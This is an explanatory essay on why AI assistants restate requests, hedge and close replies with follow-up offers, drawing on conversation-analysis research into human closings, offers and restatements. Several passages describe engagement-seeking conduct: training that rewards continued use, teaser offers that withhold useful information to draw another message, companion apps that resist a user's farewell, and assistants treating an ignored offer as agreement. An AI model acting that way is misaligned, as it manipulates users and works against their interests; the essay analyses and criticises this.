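# Conversational habits of AI assistants and what they reveal about training incentives

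## What the habits are and how an assistant could acquire them

AI assistants are programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, that answer requests in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Regular users tend to notice that assistants often repeat the question, qualify what they are about to say, summarize what they have just said and end by offering to do more. The closing offer in particular can make users suspect that a company has trained its assistant to keep people talking.

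This short constructed example contains all of these habits. A user asks, "How long should I boil an egg if I want a hard yolk?" The assistant replies with one paragraph, split here into its parts.

| Wording of the reply | What it is |
|---|---|
| You'd like to know how long to boil an egg so that the yolk sets hard. | Restatement (of the request) |
| Cooking times can vary, but generally speaking, | Hedge |
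| ten minutes in boiling water is enough. | Answer |
| In short, boil the egg for ten minutes and you will have a hard yolk. | Restatement (a summary of the answer) |
| Would you like me to suggest some recipes that use hard-boiled eggs? | Follow-up offer |

Seven of the reply's 57 words answer the question. A restatement repeats or summarises either the user's request or the assistant's own answer. A hedge marks a statement as less than certain, or limits the speaker's commitment to it. A follow-up offer is a closing line that proposes further help. A teaser is a follow-up offer that hints at something useful but withholds it, as in "There is one trick that makes the shell slip right off. Want to know what it is?"

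Any of these habits can help. Water boils at a lower temperature high in the mountains, so "allow a few minutes more at altitude" would be a useful hedge, whereas a cook can't act on "cooking times can vary". Repeating the request is a sensible check when the request is long or muddled, but this one was short and clear.

### When a habit is a verbal tic

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) define a verbal tic as "a recurrent expression or discourse pattern only weakly tied to local communicative need" in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, a review of research and user discussion covering eight developers. Showing that an expression recurs takes many observations, across comparable conversations or within one long one, so the egg reply cannot establish a tic by itself. Someone also has to judge, for each exchange, how weakly the expression is tied to what the exchange needs.

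Counting settles only the recurrence. Technical writing has to repeat its terms, and reassurance may be the right response to someone who has just disclosed something painful, however often an assistant gives it. Wu and colleagues therefore propose two rates:

- incidence = replies that contain the pattern ÷ all eligible replies
- unwarranted incidence = replies in which at least one use of the pattern is unnecessary or inappropriate ÷ all eligible replies

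Suppose one assistant closes 60 of 100 cooking answers with an offer, and annotators judge 15 of those offers out of place. Its incidence is 0.60 and its unwarranted incidence is 0.15. A second assistant makes 30 offers in 100 answers, all out of place. It has half the incidence but twice the unwarranted incidence, so ranking the two by incidence would put them in the wrong order. Unwarranted incidence is much harder to measure because it depends on people agreeing about what an exchange needed. Wu and colleagues collected no new replies for their review and give no values for either rate. They add that longer replies leave more room for any pattern to appear, which is a reason to report length alongside both rates.

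Comparing models with human writers also helps, provided the humans are writing for a similar purpose. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) did this for a different habit, the emphatic self-correction of "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Boggia counted such constructions in texts from three sizes of Claude and in human texts of the same genres. In oratory, the models produced 33.5 per 10,000 words and human speakers 14.9. In informal question-and-answer writing, the models produced 1.3 and humans 8.2. Without the human comparison, the models' rate of 22.0 in argumentative essays would also have stood out, but human essayists reached 17.2, and the difference was well within chance. The samples were small, and neither the oratory difference nor the question-and-answer difference would survive a strict correction for the number of genres compared, so Boggia treats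 both as suggestive.

Searching for phrases can overcount tics, as the same essay shows. When Boggia checked an Italian version of the search against hand-labelled passages, 82% of its hits in model text were real self-corrections, but only 17% of its hits in human text were. The rest were mostly ordinary uses of "but". A search for "would you like" has the same weakness, because it includes questions that an assistant had good reason to ask.

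### Offers and clarifying questions

An assistant asks a clarifying question when it needs the answer to do the task. If the user had typed only "How long should I boil an egg?", then "Do you want the yolk soft or hard?" would be a clarifying question, since the answer changes the cooking time. A follow-up offer, like the one about the recipe, comes after the task is done. One way to tell the two apart is to consider whether the task would still be complete if the user never replied. It would be after a follow-up offer, but after a clarifying question it would be undone or based on a guess.

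Grammar is a poor guide here. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes an example in which a user asks the assistant to arrange a business trip to London. Before booking, the assistant lists the dates, the hotel area and a spending limit of $4,000, then asks whether it should go ahead. It needs a yes because it is about to spend the user's money, even though the question looks like a closing offer. In another example, the assistant declines to reproduce a whole book and proposes a plot summary or character list. This has the form of a follow-up offer, but it replaces an answer the assistant cannot give, so it is much easier to justify than the egg recipes. Some questions belong to neither group, such as "Are you making the pizzas from scratch?", which OpenAI approves as a response to news of a pizza party. It doesn't offer help,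 and no task depends on the answer.

Asking clarifying questions can also become a habit. OpenAI warned in the same document against "unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions". It preferred that an assistant respond to an unclear request with a robust answer or a safe guess where it can, and state its assumptions. One line giving the times for a soft yolk and a hard yolk would be enough to answer the bare egg question.

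A user can accept, revise, refuse or ignore an offer, and this response is called its uptake. Assistants that keep a memory of past conversations sometimes treat an ignored offer as a mild yes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, built 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining future sales pitches without consulting the user. In one version of the history the user accepts, and in another the user moves on without answering. When the occasion later arises, the assistant should act in the first case and ask in the second, and it scored a point only if it got both right. Across four models and six ways of supplying the history, no combination got more than 23% of the pairs right. An offer of recipes matters less than a standing arrangement, but a user who ignores it has not agreed to it either.

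### How training and prompting shape a reply

Developers build an assistant in stages, and a habit can enter at any of them.

The first is pretraining. The model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of mostly human writing, and picks up whatever regularities help it predict. At this stage it continues text and has no settled role, so given the egg question, it might produce an answer or a second question from the same imaginary cookery forum. Boggia suspects that models learn the "not this but that" construction from advertising copy and motivational posts in web text, and calls this explanation plausible but so far unmeasured.

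Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to act as an assistant. The developer collects example conversations with good replies and trains the model to reproduce those replies. If most of them end by offering more help, the model learns to end its own replies that way. People write some of the examples and earlier models generate others, so a new model can pick up an older model's mannerisms.

An assistant could also acquire habits from rater preferences. A rater, who may be a person or another model, compares two replies to the same request and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a score. In reinforcement learning, the assistant then writes large numbers of replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The score usually applies to the whole reply, so when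 an egg reply scores well because it is correct and easy to follow, training also reinforces its closing offer, even if the offer contributed nothing. Developers can also base rewards on automatic tests or a grader for a particular style, and they could in principle use records of what users did next.

The last influence is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company running the product places before the conversation, usually where the user can't see it. The prompt doesn't change the trained model and affects its replies only while it is present. The same model can therefore end its replies with offers of further help in one app but not in another, so a difference between two apps may come from their prompts.

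### Five candidate causes

Each of the following could have put the recipe offer at the end of the egg reply.

The simplest explanation is imitation of human service talk. Shop and call-centre staff ask whether there is anything else they can do, and a model trained on human text can easily learn the line. If imitation is the cause, a model without preference training should already show the habit when it continues a service conversation, at roughly the points where human staff would. Some evidence suggests that later training stages also contribute. Boggia cites a large comparison by Reinhart and colleagues in which models tuned to follow instructions differed from human writers in grammar and rhetoric more than untuned models did. However, that comparison did not look at offers specifically, and instruction tuning includes example replies that may copy service talk.

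Rater preference is the second candidate. Raters may like an offer because it seems attentive, or a summary because it makes a reply look thorough. If so, they should prefer a reply with the habit to the same reply without it. Boggia thinks preference training is probably the main source of the self-correction habit, but acknowledges that this is an inference. The inference extends Juzek and Ward's study of single words such as "delve", but that study left the cause open, and Boggia measured no model from before preference training.

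A developer could also reward continued use directly, by scoring replies higher when the user sends another message, stays longer or comes back the next day. Behaviour shaped by such a signal is engagement-seeking, whether or not it benefits the user. This training would probably favour whatever draws the next message, so teasers would become more common relative to plain offers, and offers would persist even where users get nothing out of them.

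Written instructions are a more mundane possible cause. A model can receive them in its system prompt or be trained to follow a document such as the Model Spec. In the 2025 version, OpenAI approved "Anything else I can help you with?" as a response to a user who says thank you, but marked nearly the same question as a violation once the user has said "Talk to you later!" If instructions cause a habit, it should appear in the situations they describe and change after the developer rewrites them. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated 29 October 2026, announced a version organised around five values, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that it drops most of the style rules. Any effect may take time to appear, because training can lag behind the document. In Boggia's Italian tests, a one-line instruction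 cut the self-correction habit by between half and nearly three-quarters, but that result doesn't show whether an instruction had produced the habit.

The last possible explanation is that the habit spreads from a reward meant for something else. A developer may reward caution in medical answers and then find the same caution in answers about eggs. If a habit spreads this way, it should be most common where the original reward applied and become more common elsewhere as that training proceeds. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports one such case, tracing the frequent use of goblin metaphors to a reward for a playful personality.

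One habit may well have several of these causes. A model could pick up the closing offer from service talk, raters could then favour it, and a written guideline could approve it, in which case removing the guideline might change very little. The parts of the egg reply may also have different causes, since the hedge could come from a reward for caution and the offer from raters. Users' complaints cannot show which causes are responsible. Wu and colleagues point out that public reports are useful for finding habits worth testing but cannot isolate training mechanisms inside a particular service.

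A company might find that people who receive closing offers stay longer, but this effect of the product would not show that the assistant was trained for engagement. The training objective is what the developer's reward signal scored, and offers could lengthen conversations even if the signal never scored length. Raters may have liked the offers, and users may stay because the extra help is good. Features outside the model, such as memory, can also keep people on a product.

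Neither a developer's stated intentions nor the wording of a reply can show how an assistant acquired a habit. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise replies for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The company concedes in the same post that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, so a developer could make this commitment honestly and still produce an assistant whose offers prolong conversations to no one's benefit. The test instructions in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) direct a grader to flag "engagement hooks", which include cliffhangers and withholding information that the assistant could give at once. The line about the eggshell trick would rightly fail that test, but a model trained only on raters' choices could have written the same line.

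## Recordings of human talk: how people end conversations

If assistants learned their closing offers by copying people, the offers should come at roughly the points where people make them. Recordings are a better guide to those points than memory, since few of us could recall word for word how we ended our last phone call. Conversation analysis, a branch of sociology, uses recordings to study how speakers organise talk turn by turn. Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson developed it in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Analysts collect talk that would have taken place without them, such as phone calls and visits to the doctor, and transcribe it in enough detail to show pauses, overlaps and stressed words.

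Conversation analysts judge what a turn did mainly by the turn that came next. In *Opening up Closings*, Schegloff and Sacks (1973) describe a call in which Jack phones Judy with an invitation and learns that she is going out to dinner. He tells her to get dressed and "collect some of that free food", and adds that they will make it another time. Grammatically, he is giving a command, but Judy replies "Okay then Jack", and they say goodbye. Her reply shows that she heard a proposal to end the call, and it doesn't commit her to getting dressed.

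A few calls like this can show that speakers have a way of doing something, but not how often they use it. We also can't tell from a polite "okay" whether the speaker was glad to go.

Much of the analysis of closings depends on adjacency pairs, which are two consecutive turns by different speakers in which the type of the first limits what the second should be. A question should be followed by an answer, a greeting by a greeting, and an offer by an acceptance or a refusal. Once someone has produced the first part, they should stop and let the other person supply the second. "Would you like me to suggest some recipes that use hard-boiled eggs?" is a first part, so if one person said it to another, the listener would be expected to say yes or no right away.

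### Why people can't just stop

In ordinary conversation, one person speaks at a time and the speaker keeps changing. Whenever a turn reaches a possible end, someone else may start another. These rules include no way to stop, so Schegloff and Sacks ask how two people arrive together at a point where one finishes, the other doesn't speak, and neither hears the silence as a missing turn.

People can't solve the problem of ending a conversation by just falling silent. While the rules of turn-taking are in force, the other person attributes a silence to whoever should have spoken and looks for a reason behind it. In one recording, a woman recounts how a man due to visit San Francisco phoned his hosts, who were already paying for his room, and asked them to book one for his parents too. After a deep silence at the other end, he added that his parents would pay for themselves.

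An exchange of goodbyes partly solves the problem of how to end a conversation. One person says goodbye to propose ending it now, and the other says it back to show that they understand and agree. After that, neither is expected to say more. Someone who says "good-bye" and leaves no room for a reply comes across as angry or brusque.

People can't say goodbye at just any point, because a goodbye ends the conversation in the next turn and shuts out anything either speaker still meant to bring up. Speakers often hold a subject back until it fits something the other person has said, and that moment may never come. Schegloff and Sacks cite a student newspaper's report on engineering students at Columbia University who met with their dean to air complaints and aired none. "The conversation never got around to that," one of them explained. Putting off news is especially risky, since it may no longer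 count as news by the next conversation.

### A phone closing, step by step

Speakers deal with this by leading up to the goodbye in steps. The end of a call between Dorrinne and Theresa, in the same collection, contains all of them.

1. They shut down the topic. Theresa remarks that things always work out for the best, and Dorrinne says "Oh certainly". A proverb is easy to agree with and gives the other person little to develop. An "Okay?" answered by "Alright" can do the same job.
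2. Dorrinne offers to close by saying "Alright Tess". This is a pre-closing, a turn that offers to end a conversation while leaving room for anything unsaid. A drawn-out "We-ell" or "So-oo" works too. The speaker takes a turn, adds nothing with it and so passes.
3. Theresa can now raise something new without seeming to change the subject abruptly. She passes as well, with "Uh huh, Okay", and the possible closing becomes an actual one.
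4. They exchange farewells, "G'bye" and "Goodnight".

A pre-closing may not end the conversation. In one 85-page transcript, the first possible pre-closing comes on page 20. Schegloff and Sacks see this as a virtue, since pre-closings exist partly to allow further talk. Still, ending is the default after a pre-closing, and the conversation continues only if somebody brings something up.

Other pre-closings give a reason for ending, and many appeal to the other person's interests. A caller says "I'll let you go", and the person who answered says "This is costing you a lot of money". One caller learned early on that her friend was watching the television series *Daktari*, and ended the call by letting her get back to it. "I gotta go" is blunter. It can interrupt a topic and doesn't invite the other person to add anything. An assistant's follow-up offer also appeals to the other person's interests,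 but as a reason to continue.

Speakers can also leave a closing after it has begun. *Moving out of closings* (Button, 1987) covers the subject at length, and Schegloff and Sacks had already described several cases. In one, a caller asks Crandall, who seems to be a broadcaster, what something costs. After getting her answer, she says "Okay, thank you" and he replies "Okay dear". Then she says "Oh by the way" and praises the new programming. Crandall asks her to put that in a letter to a Mister Fairchild, and they close again, with more okays and another thank-you before the farewells. "By the way" marks the remark as out of place, which suggests that both of them treat the closing as a part of the call where only certain things belong. In another case, two people have been arranging at length to see each other when one says "I did wanna tell you", stressing "did", and breaks the news of a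 death. A third caller starts up again after the last "bye bye", then admits that he had nothing particular to say and didn't feel like hanging up.

### "Anything else?" in service talk

Service staff often make the invitation explicit. OpenDialog's *Closing*, a design pattern from a chatbot-building platform, includes an example from Moore and Arar (2018). The customer says "ok", which closes the request. The agent asks "Anything else?", the customer says no, and they wish each other a good day and say goodbye. OpenDialog labels the question a last topic check. The example is a template rather than a recording, so it can't show how often real staff follow it, but its order closely matches the phone calls. The question comes at the same point as "Alright Tess" and gives the customer the same choice between raising something and letting the talk end.

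An agent makes a last-topic check after the customer has accepted what they came for, whereas the egg assistant made its offer in the same message as its answer, before the user could say whether the answer was enough.

"Anything else?" also leaves the choice of topic to the customer. Conversation analysts distinguish between eliciting a topic, as "What's new?" does, and nominating one. "Anything else?" elicits a topic, while the recipe offer nominates one. A user who wanted to know how to store the eggs would have to pass over the recipes and ask their own question, just as if the assistant had offered nothing.

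The order of the steps also helps explain a distinction in OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec. When a user said thanks, the Spec accepted asking whether there was anything else, but it rejected nearly the same question after "Talk to you later!" Thanks can close one request and leave room for another. A farewell calls for one in return, and asking about further topics at that point reopens a conversation the user has just closed.

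OpenDialog acknowledges that a closing also "creates an opportunity for upsells, feedback requests or other added value moves". Sellers used the ends of conversations commercially long before language models could copy the practice. A model trained on service conversations could therefore reproduce this sales habit even if its developer never rewarded it for keeping users talking.

### A trial of "something else" and "anything else"

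In *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care*, Heritage, Robinson, Elliott and colleagues (2007) tested whether asking patients if they have more to discuss brings out concerns they would otherwise leave unmentioned. They recruited 20 family physicians, half in Los Angeles County and half in a midsized town in Pennsylvania, and 224 patients who had come about an acute condition. Each patient listed their concerns in a survey before the visit. The researchers videotaped the visit, surveyed the patient again afterwards, and counted a concern as unmet if it was on the list and the visit did not address it.

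Each doctor first saw four patients in the normal way. The researchers then randomly assigned each doctor one of two questions: "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" or the same question with "something" in place of "anything". The doctors watched a training video and used their question in seven more visits. They asked it near the start of the visit, right after the patient had presented the chief concern.

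In the normal visits, 37% of the patients with more than one concern left with a nontrivial one unmet, according to *Changing one word in a question from the doctor…*, a summary from the US health agency that funded the trial. Doctors had asked fewer than 5% of these patients about additional concerns. The "something" question eliminated 78% of unmet concerns, with an odds ratio of 0.154 (p = 0.001). Odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 37% chance means odds of 0.37 ÷ 0.63, or about 0.59. Multiplying by 0.154 gives odds of about 0.09, or a chance of roughly 8%.

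Heritage and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the "anything" question and normal practice (p = 0.122). Among patients who had listed more than one concern, 90% answered yes to "something" and 53% to "anything". Heritage attributes this gap to the word "any", which belongs with negative sentences. People say "I don't have any pain" but not "I have any pain", so the word suggests that the doctor expects a no. The "anything" question could still have had a modest benefit that the trial was too small to detect.

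Neither question lengthened the visits or led patients to raise more concerns that they had not listed beforehand. The successful question brought out needs that patients already had without creating new ones, which is a good standard for a closing offer.

The single word has not had the same effect in every study. In *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns*, Leydon, Stuart and colleagues report a similar trial with 21 general practitioners and 320 patients in the south of England. One group of doctors asked about "any other concerns", another asked about "some other concerns", and a control group consulted as usual. The wording made no apparent difference to the number of concerns patients discussed. It could have made little difference, because only 9 of the 252 patients with complete answers left without voicing everything they had planned to. In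 the consultations where doctors had no set question, about half of the patients volunteered a further concern or mentioned a list of them. The average consultation lasted 11.6 minutes in the "some" group and 10.2 minutes in each of the other two.

Leydon and colleagues suggest that when doctors ask the question may matter more than how they word it. That is plausible, since a concern raised at the end of an appointment gets little time, and doctors who weren't given a set question tended to ask late. But every doctor with a set question was told to ask it early, so the trial did not compare asking the same question early and late. It was also a feasibility study of volunteer patients and reported only descriptive statistics. The two trials support asking in settings where people are leaving with unmet needs and doctors rarely ask, but they give much weaker support to any particular wording.

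People may interpret even a well-placed question narrowly. In *How patients understand physicians' solicitations of additional concerns*, Robinson and Heritage (2016) analysed 144 videotaped visits and found that patients took questions such as "Are there some other issues you'd like to address?" to be about new problems. They were less likely to mention conditions that a doctor had already diagnosed, which make up much of chronic care. Users could similarly take an assistant's "Anything else?" to mean another task, and so not mention that the last answer confused them.

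### Whether conversations end when people want them to

People negotiate the end of a conversation with some care, but still tend not to leave when they would like to. In 2021, Adam Mastroianni and colleagues published a study of 932 conversations. In the study's online survey, which had 806 participants according to Loughborough University, people answered questions about their most recent conversation, usually with a spouse, relative or friend. In the laboratory, 252 strangers talked in pairs about anything they liked for between one and 45 minutes.

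About 2% of conversations ended when both people wanted them to, the Harvard Gazette reported in *Know why conversations either seem too short or too long?*, and 30% ended when at least one of them did. In 46% both people wanted to finish sooner, and in 10% both wanted to go on. Only the laboratory study could compare both partners' wishes, so the 2% amounts to two or three pairs out of 126. About 69% of the strangers had felt ready to stop at some point. Yet on average they wanted nearly a minute more, because the extra time some people wanted offset the time others wanted to cut.

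According to Mastroianni, this happens because partners want to talk for different lengths of time and hide what they want out of politeness, so neither can adjust to the other. Participants misjudged how long their partner wanted to talk by about 64%. The problem is clearest in pairs where both people wanted to leave, because either could have ended the conversation earlier and the other would have been relieved.

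The Conversation (2021) published a more cheerful reading, in which the 2% is "a cause for celebration" because the other 98% of conversations show people cooperating until they can part without offending each other. That fits the phone recordings, but the study can't confirm it, because participants' reports of when they had wanted to stop don't show how any conversation ended. The survey also relied on people's memory of a conversation and their estimate of its length.

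These results are a reason not to treat the length of a conversation as a measure of how much people wanted it. That reason is a little weaker for chats with assistants, because a user can leave without being rude. It still applies if the assistant keeps the user there with a teaser that withholds something they need.

### What is left for a closing to do in typed chat

The closing problem arises because people take silence to mean that someone has missed their turn to speak, and because ending politely requires both people to agree. Neither is true of an ordinary typed exchange with an assistant, which normally writes only after the user sends a message. A user who has learned how long to boil an egg can stop replying without leaving anyone to wonder why.

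Schegloff and Sacks limited their account by setting apart people in a "continuing state of incipient talk", such as members of a household in their living room, colleagues who share an office and passengers in a car. They can lapse into silence without closing the conversation and start again without a greeting. A chat thread is similar, since the user can come back after an hour and type the next question. The likeness isn't perfect, because the passengers stay together during the silence and the user may never return.

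Typed conversations can still need a closing. Schegloff and Sacks look at how talk fits into the occasion around it, and reject a simple division between phone calls and face-to-face talk. Two friends arranging dinner by text may need a final "great, see you then", because each could otherwise wonder whether the plan is settled. Assistants can face the problem too, since a voice assistant has to work out whether a pause means the user is thinking or has finished.

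For typed chat with an assistant, the jobs that a human closing does come out as follows.

| What a closing does between people | What remains of it in typed chat |
|---|---|
| Lets both fall silent without offence | Nothing, since silence offends nobody |
| Shows that both agree to end | Nothing, since the user can end the chat alone |
| Gives people time to get ready to leave | Almost nothing, since the user sets the pace |
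| Makes room for thanks, good wishes and future plans | A courtesy that some users may enjoy |
| Shows whether the request has been met | A real use, since a user who leaves gives no sign either way |
| Lets people raise what they have not yet mentioned | A real use, though a less urgent one because the thread stays open |

OpenDialog recommends a closing pattern for most conversations, on the grounds that a sudden stop would feel weird. This is reasonable when the user has begun to say goodbye, since a short farewell is then the natural reply. But it doesn't justify putting a closing line after every answer, when the user may have more questions, or resisting a user's farewell, as some companion apps do.

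The case for helping users raise an unmet need is stronger, and the American trial shows that people can leave with one when nobody asks. The effect of asking is probably smaller in chat, because a user who forgets a question can type it a minute later, while a patient who forgets to mention a rash may have to book another appointment. The doctors also asked before they began work on the main complaint, while there was still time to plan the visit around the answer. The nearest equivalent for an assistant would be to ask, before starting a long report, whether it should cover anything else.

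Some users have a need they don't know about. The cook in the mountains can't ask about altitude if they have never heard that it matters, and a general "Anything else?" won't help them. The assistant could offer to explain how altitude affects boiling, but a few words about it in the answer would also help and would save the cook from sending another message.

The other function of closings that still applies in chat is checking whether the request has been met. When someone phones about a single matter, they can show that they are satisfied by saying "okay" after the answer, or that they are not by declining to go along with a move to end the call. A chat user who stops typing may have fixed the problem or given up on it. An assistant could find out which by asking "Did that clear the error?" once the user has had a chance to try the fix, but not by offering to write a guide to common errors.

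## Recordings of human talk: offers, restatements and hedges

People make offers at any point in a conversation, and recordings show what prompts these offers and how others respond. The recordings also show people restating what someone has just told them and hedging their own statements. Once we understand what offers, restatements and hedges do between people, we can ask whether an assistant's versions serve similar purposes.

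### Why refusing takes more work than accepting

*Benefactors and Beneficiaries* (Clayman and Heritage, 2014) analyses two recorded offers. In the first, Gordon, who doesn't drive, has arranged to have a drink with Dana on Sunday. She asks whether he wants her to "pop over", and he replies "Please." In the second, Edgerton offers to shop for a friend whose wife has hurt her back. The friend pauses for 0.7 seconds, calls the offer "most kind", says no "at the moment" and explains that they still have two boys at home.

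Acceptance is the preferred response to an offer, meaning the kind of reply the speaker designs the offer to get. Refusal is a dispreferred response. These terms describe how people word and time their replies, not what they want, since someone may say a quick yes to a visit they dread. A preferred response usually comes promptly and needs little besides the yes. A dispreferred one tends to come late, in softer wording and with a reason. When Ros invites Bea over for coffee, Bea calls the idea "awfully sweet", says she doesn't think she can make it, and explains that she is running an advertisement in the paper and has to stay near the phone.

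Bea gives her circumstances as the reason for refusing, so she doesn't suggest that she would dislike the visit, and her compliment acknowledges Ros's generosity. In the examples Clayman and Heritage examined, people praised the kindness of an offer only when they were turning it down. Those who accepted simply said "thank you" or "lovely".

Refusals tend to start with a delay, so the person making an offer can often tell that one is coming. Davidson (1984), in *Subsequent versions of invitations, offers, requests, and proposals*, studied what speakers do after a silence or a weak agreement. They can take either as a sign of possible rejection, and may give a new version of the offer before the other person has clearly said no.

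In one of Clayman and Heritage's transcripts, Lottie offers to collect her sister Emma and take her to the beauty parlor. Emma pauses, then asks what for, since she has just done her own hair. Lottie suggests going to the store instead and, talking over the start of Emma's answer, adds "or Richard's?" Emma has already bought everything. After nearly a second of silence, Emma says that if Lottie wants her to go to the beauty parlor, she will. They settle on lunch at Richard's after Lottie's appointment, and by then it is fairly clear that Lottie wanted company.

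An assistant in a typed chat can't hear a pause, and a user can turn an offer down by ignoring it. Refusing is therefore much easier for the user than it was for Bea, although some people may still feel obliged to type "no, thanks". Between people, silence after an offer is a sign of refusal, which is another reason for an assistant not to treat an ignored offer as a yes.

### How the wording of an offer fits the need

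In *Offers of assistance*, Curl (2006) compared offers in telephone calls and found that their grammar depended on how the need had come to light. Callers who had phoned to make an offer used "if", as in the invented example "If you need somewhere to stay, we have a spare room." Speakers who had worked out from earlier talk that the other person might have a problem always used "do you want me to". No speaker used "do you want" when the other person had stated the problem openly.

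According to Curl, some ways of making an offer emphasize the speaker's own initiative, and others bring out a wish that the other person has left unspoken. "Do you want me to" is of the second kind, but someone who has described a problem has already made the wish clear. In one of Clayman and Heritage's examples, Fred wants to wear a blouse in Las Vegas that weekend, but the buttonholer at home is broken. Laura, who made the blouse, replies that she had already promised to do the buttonholes. If she had asked "Do you want me to do them?", she might have sounded as though she hadn't been listening.

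Dana's offer to Gordon also fits the pattern. She begins "I'll poh-", breaks off and restarts with "D'you want me to pop over". Clayman and Heritage suggest that she didn't want to seem too eager, since the two had once been a couple. But Gordon had also said nothing about how they would get to each other, so we would expect the second version from Curl's finding anyway.

An assistant's "Would you like me to…" is close to "do you want me to", which people used when they had detected a need in the conversation, but the egg question contains no sign that the user needs recipes. "If you want, I can…" looks more like the wording Curl's callers used when they had phoned to make an offer. That wording may suit an unprompted offer better, although an assistant adds its offer after answering something else.

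### Help that comes without an offer

People often help each other without offering first. In *Recruitment*, Kendrick and Drew (2016) collected about 300 cases from video recordings of friends, relatives and colleagues. They use "recruitment" for all the ways one person comes to help another with a practical difficulty, and they arrange these on a scale from asking outright to doing nothing to get help.

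| How the need came to light | What happened |
|---|---|
| Request | Graham, with a cigarette to light, asked Daniel to pass the matches, and Daniel tossed them over. |
| Report of a problem | Kerry complained about having to eat dinner on camera, and James offered to turn the camera off. |
| Cry of trouble | Travis said "oh god" while signing a form on his knee, and Kevin offered him a stack of papers to lean on. |
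| Visible difficulty | Mark tilted his head to look at a picture that was upside down for him, and Rachael held up the book. |
| Foreseeable difficulty | Becky got up to answer her phone, and Shannon slid her chair out of the way. |

Only the request obliged anyone to help. In the other cases people had an opportunity to help, and Rachael and Shannon did so without offering first. Shannon would have delayed Becky by asking "Would you like me to move my chair?"

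Kevin did ask, "You want that?", and Travis answered, "No. I'll cope." Kevin had to guess what the trouble was, and he offered something Travis could do without. His wording is also a reason not to apply Curl's rule too widely. He used "want" right after an open cry of trouble, which Curl's telephone speakers did not do, but he was holding the papers out as he spoke.

Needs can also go unnoticed. Liz rubbed her lip while sitting on the grass with Charlotte, but Charlotte happened to look away, so Liz eventually had to ask for the moisturizer. Alison stood frowning with a hand on her chin until she spotted the lighter she was looking for, and nobody else saw that she had a problem. Kendrick and Drew chose cases in which someone needed or received help, so their collection can't show how often people offer help that nobody needs.

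An assistant has only the user's text and any files, but some of these cases have close equivalents in writing. A user who writes "The shells keep tearing" is reporting a problem. A cook who mentions living in the mountains has a foreseeable difficulty, and the assistant can deal with it by giving a longer cooking time, just as Shannon moved her chair.

### Who gains from an offer

A person making an offer presents it as work they will do for someone else's benefit. Clayman and Heritage distinguish this presentation from who would really gain. In an example they borrow from the linguist Susan Ervin-Tripp, you are cutting carrots with a large knife when a small child asks, "Can I help?" You may hear an offer if the child is good at slicing carrots, or a plea for permission if you doubt the child's skill.

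The listener's judgement about who benefits can override the wording. At one family dinner, a father words a request to his son as an offer, "You wanna pass down the string beans", and the son says no. Clayman and Heritage examined only two requests that speakers had presented as offers, this one and Lottie's, and both met resistance. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but Emma plainly took account of what Lottie wanted as well as what she said.

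People who offer help usually play down the trouble it will take, so the other person owes them less. Dana does this with "pop over". Ilene does the reverse when she asks the woman who is boarding her dog, "d'you want me to come over and get her? or what". The woman replies "Well please yourself dear" and reminds her that they had planned to bring the dog back.

Judging by the recordings, an apt offer should answer a need that the other person has shown or the offerer can foresee, require the offerer to take some trouble for the other person's benefit, and come while the help is still useful. That trouble is one reason people ask before they help. Edgerton would have wasted a trip to the shops if he had gone without checking.

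An assistant can write a recipe in seconds, so most of the work falls on the user, who has to read the offer, answer it and read the result. If a sentence would meet the need, the assistant might as well include it. Asking first makes more sense when the help would be long or hard to undo, like booking the London trip in OpenAI's Model Spec. A company that earned more from longer conversations could also gain from a closing offer, much as the father gained from his.

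### Restatements that people can correct

Conversation analysts use the term "formulation" for a turn in which a speaker sums up what someone has said (a gist) or spells out what it implies (an upshot). *Formulations as conversational objects* (Heritage and Watson, 1979) gave an early account of the practice. *Conversation analysis and the study of social institutions* (Roca-Cuberes, 2014) explains it with an invented example, in which one person says that she quarrelled with John yesterday and another asks, "Do you mean that you'll be separating?" The question is an upshot because it draws out a possible implication of the quarrel.

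A formulation keeps part of what the other person said, leaves part out and changes part. It can therefore be wrong, and the other person should confirm or reject it in the next turn. Confirmation is the preferred response. A flat rejection might suggest that whoever gave the formulation hadn't been listening or hadn't understood, so people often mix some agreement into a rejection. Speakers can also use a formulation to close a topic, or a whole conversation if the topic is the last one.

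Roca-Cuberes reports that the conversation analyst Paul Drew found formulations, or restatements of what someone has said, rare in ordinary conversation but routine in psychotherapy, radio phone-ins, news interviews and industrial negotiations. If an assistant learned to restate requests from human talk, it probably learned this from professionals at work rather than from friends chatting.

Professionals don't always restate things neutrally. In a psychiatric interview at a Spanish hospital, a patient described a gift and jewellery shop that she called her business, and mentioned her "condition" as an artist. Her husband was a jeweller. The psychiatrist summed this up as "So you worked as a shop assistant basically" and described her husband as a designer. The patient said yes to both, then laughed and added that there was more to come. Roca-Cuberes argues that this summary recast her marital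 problems as a case of subordination to her husband. The two job titles are weak evidence for that, but the psychiatrist did change her occupation, and the patient didn't correct it.

Politicians are quicker to object. In a 2006 television interview, the journalist Iñaki Gabilondo asked Mariano Rajoy, then Spain's opposition leader, what would be happening with the armed Basque group ETA if he were prime minister. Rajoy described a policy of no political negotiation until ETA disarmed. "So there would not be an ETA truce now", Gabilondo said. Rajoy waited a second and replied, "Bah we do not know that". Gabilondo's restatement included a consequence that Rajoy had left unstated, and Rajoy had to take a position on it.

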